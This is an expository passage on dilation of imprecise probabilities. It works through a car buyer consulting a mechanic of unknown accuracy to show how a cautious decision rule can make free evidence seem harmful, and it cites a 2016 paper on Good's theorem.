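The last assumption is that the agent has one probability for each state. Someone with little evidence may give only a range, such as "between 0.3 and 0.9", and an answer can widen it. This widening is called dilation, and it happens easily with an expert of unknown quality.

Suppose the buyer is confident that the car has a 0.6 probability of being good, but knows only that a new mechanic's accuracy is between 0.3 and 0.9. She updates separately for each possible accuracy.

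| | Lowest probability that the car is good | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After "good" | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| After "bad" | 0.14 | 0.78 |

Whatever he says, she ends up with a wide range instead of a single number. If his accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, either answer would leave her with a range from 0 to 1.

The wider range can lead her to a worse decision. Suppose that a bad car costs her only 10 and that she is cautious, judging each action by its expected payoff at the least favorable probability in her range. Without the mechanic, she buys and expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If he says "good", the least favorable probability is 0.39. Buying at that probability would lose her 2.2 on average, so she stays home. She also stays home if he says "bad". She knows in advance that asking him will reduce her expected gain from 2 to 0, so by her own standards she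 should pay up to 2 to avoid hearing his free opinion.

She could avoid this problem by deciding in advance to buy whatever he says and keeping to that plan, but if she follows her rule, she will abandon the plan once she has heard him. A buyer who used a single figure for the expert's accuracy wouldn't have the problem. With 0.6, for example, she would still be willing to buy after either answer, so listening would do her no harm.

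*Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) argues more generally that Good's theorem fails under the plausible existing rules for deciding with imprecise beliefs, although the result depends on how an agent plans a sequence of choices. Some of these rules require an agent to avoid free evidence in certain cases, while others only permit this. The paper favors the permissive rules, under which an agent in the buyer's position may refuse to listen but never has to.
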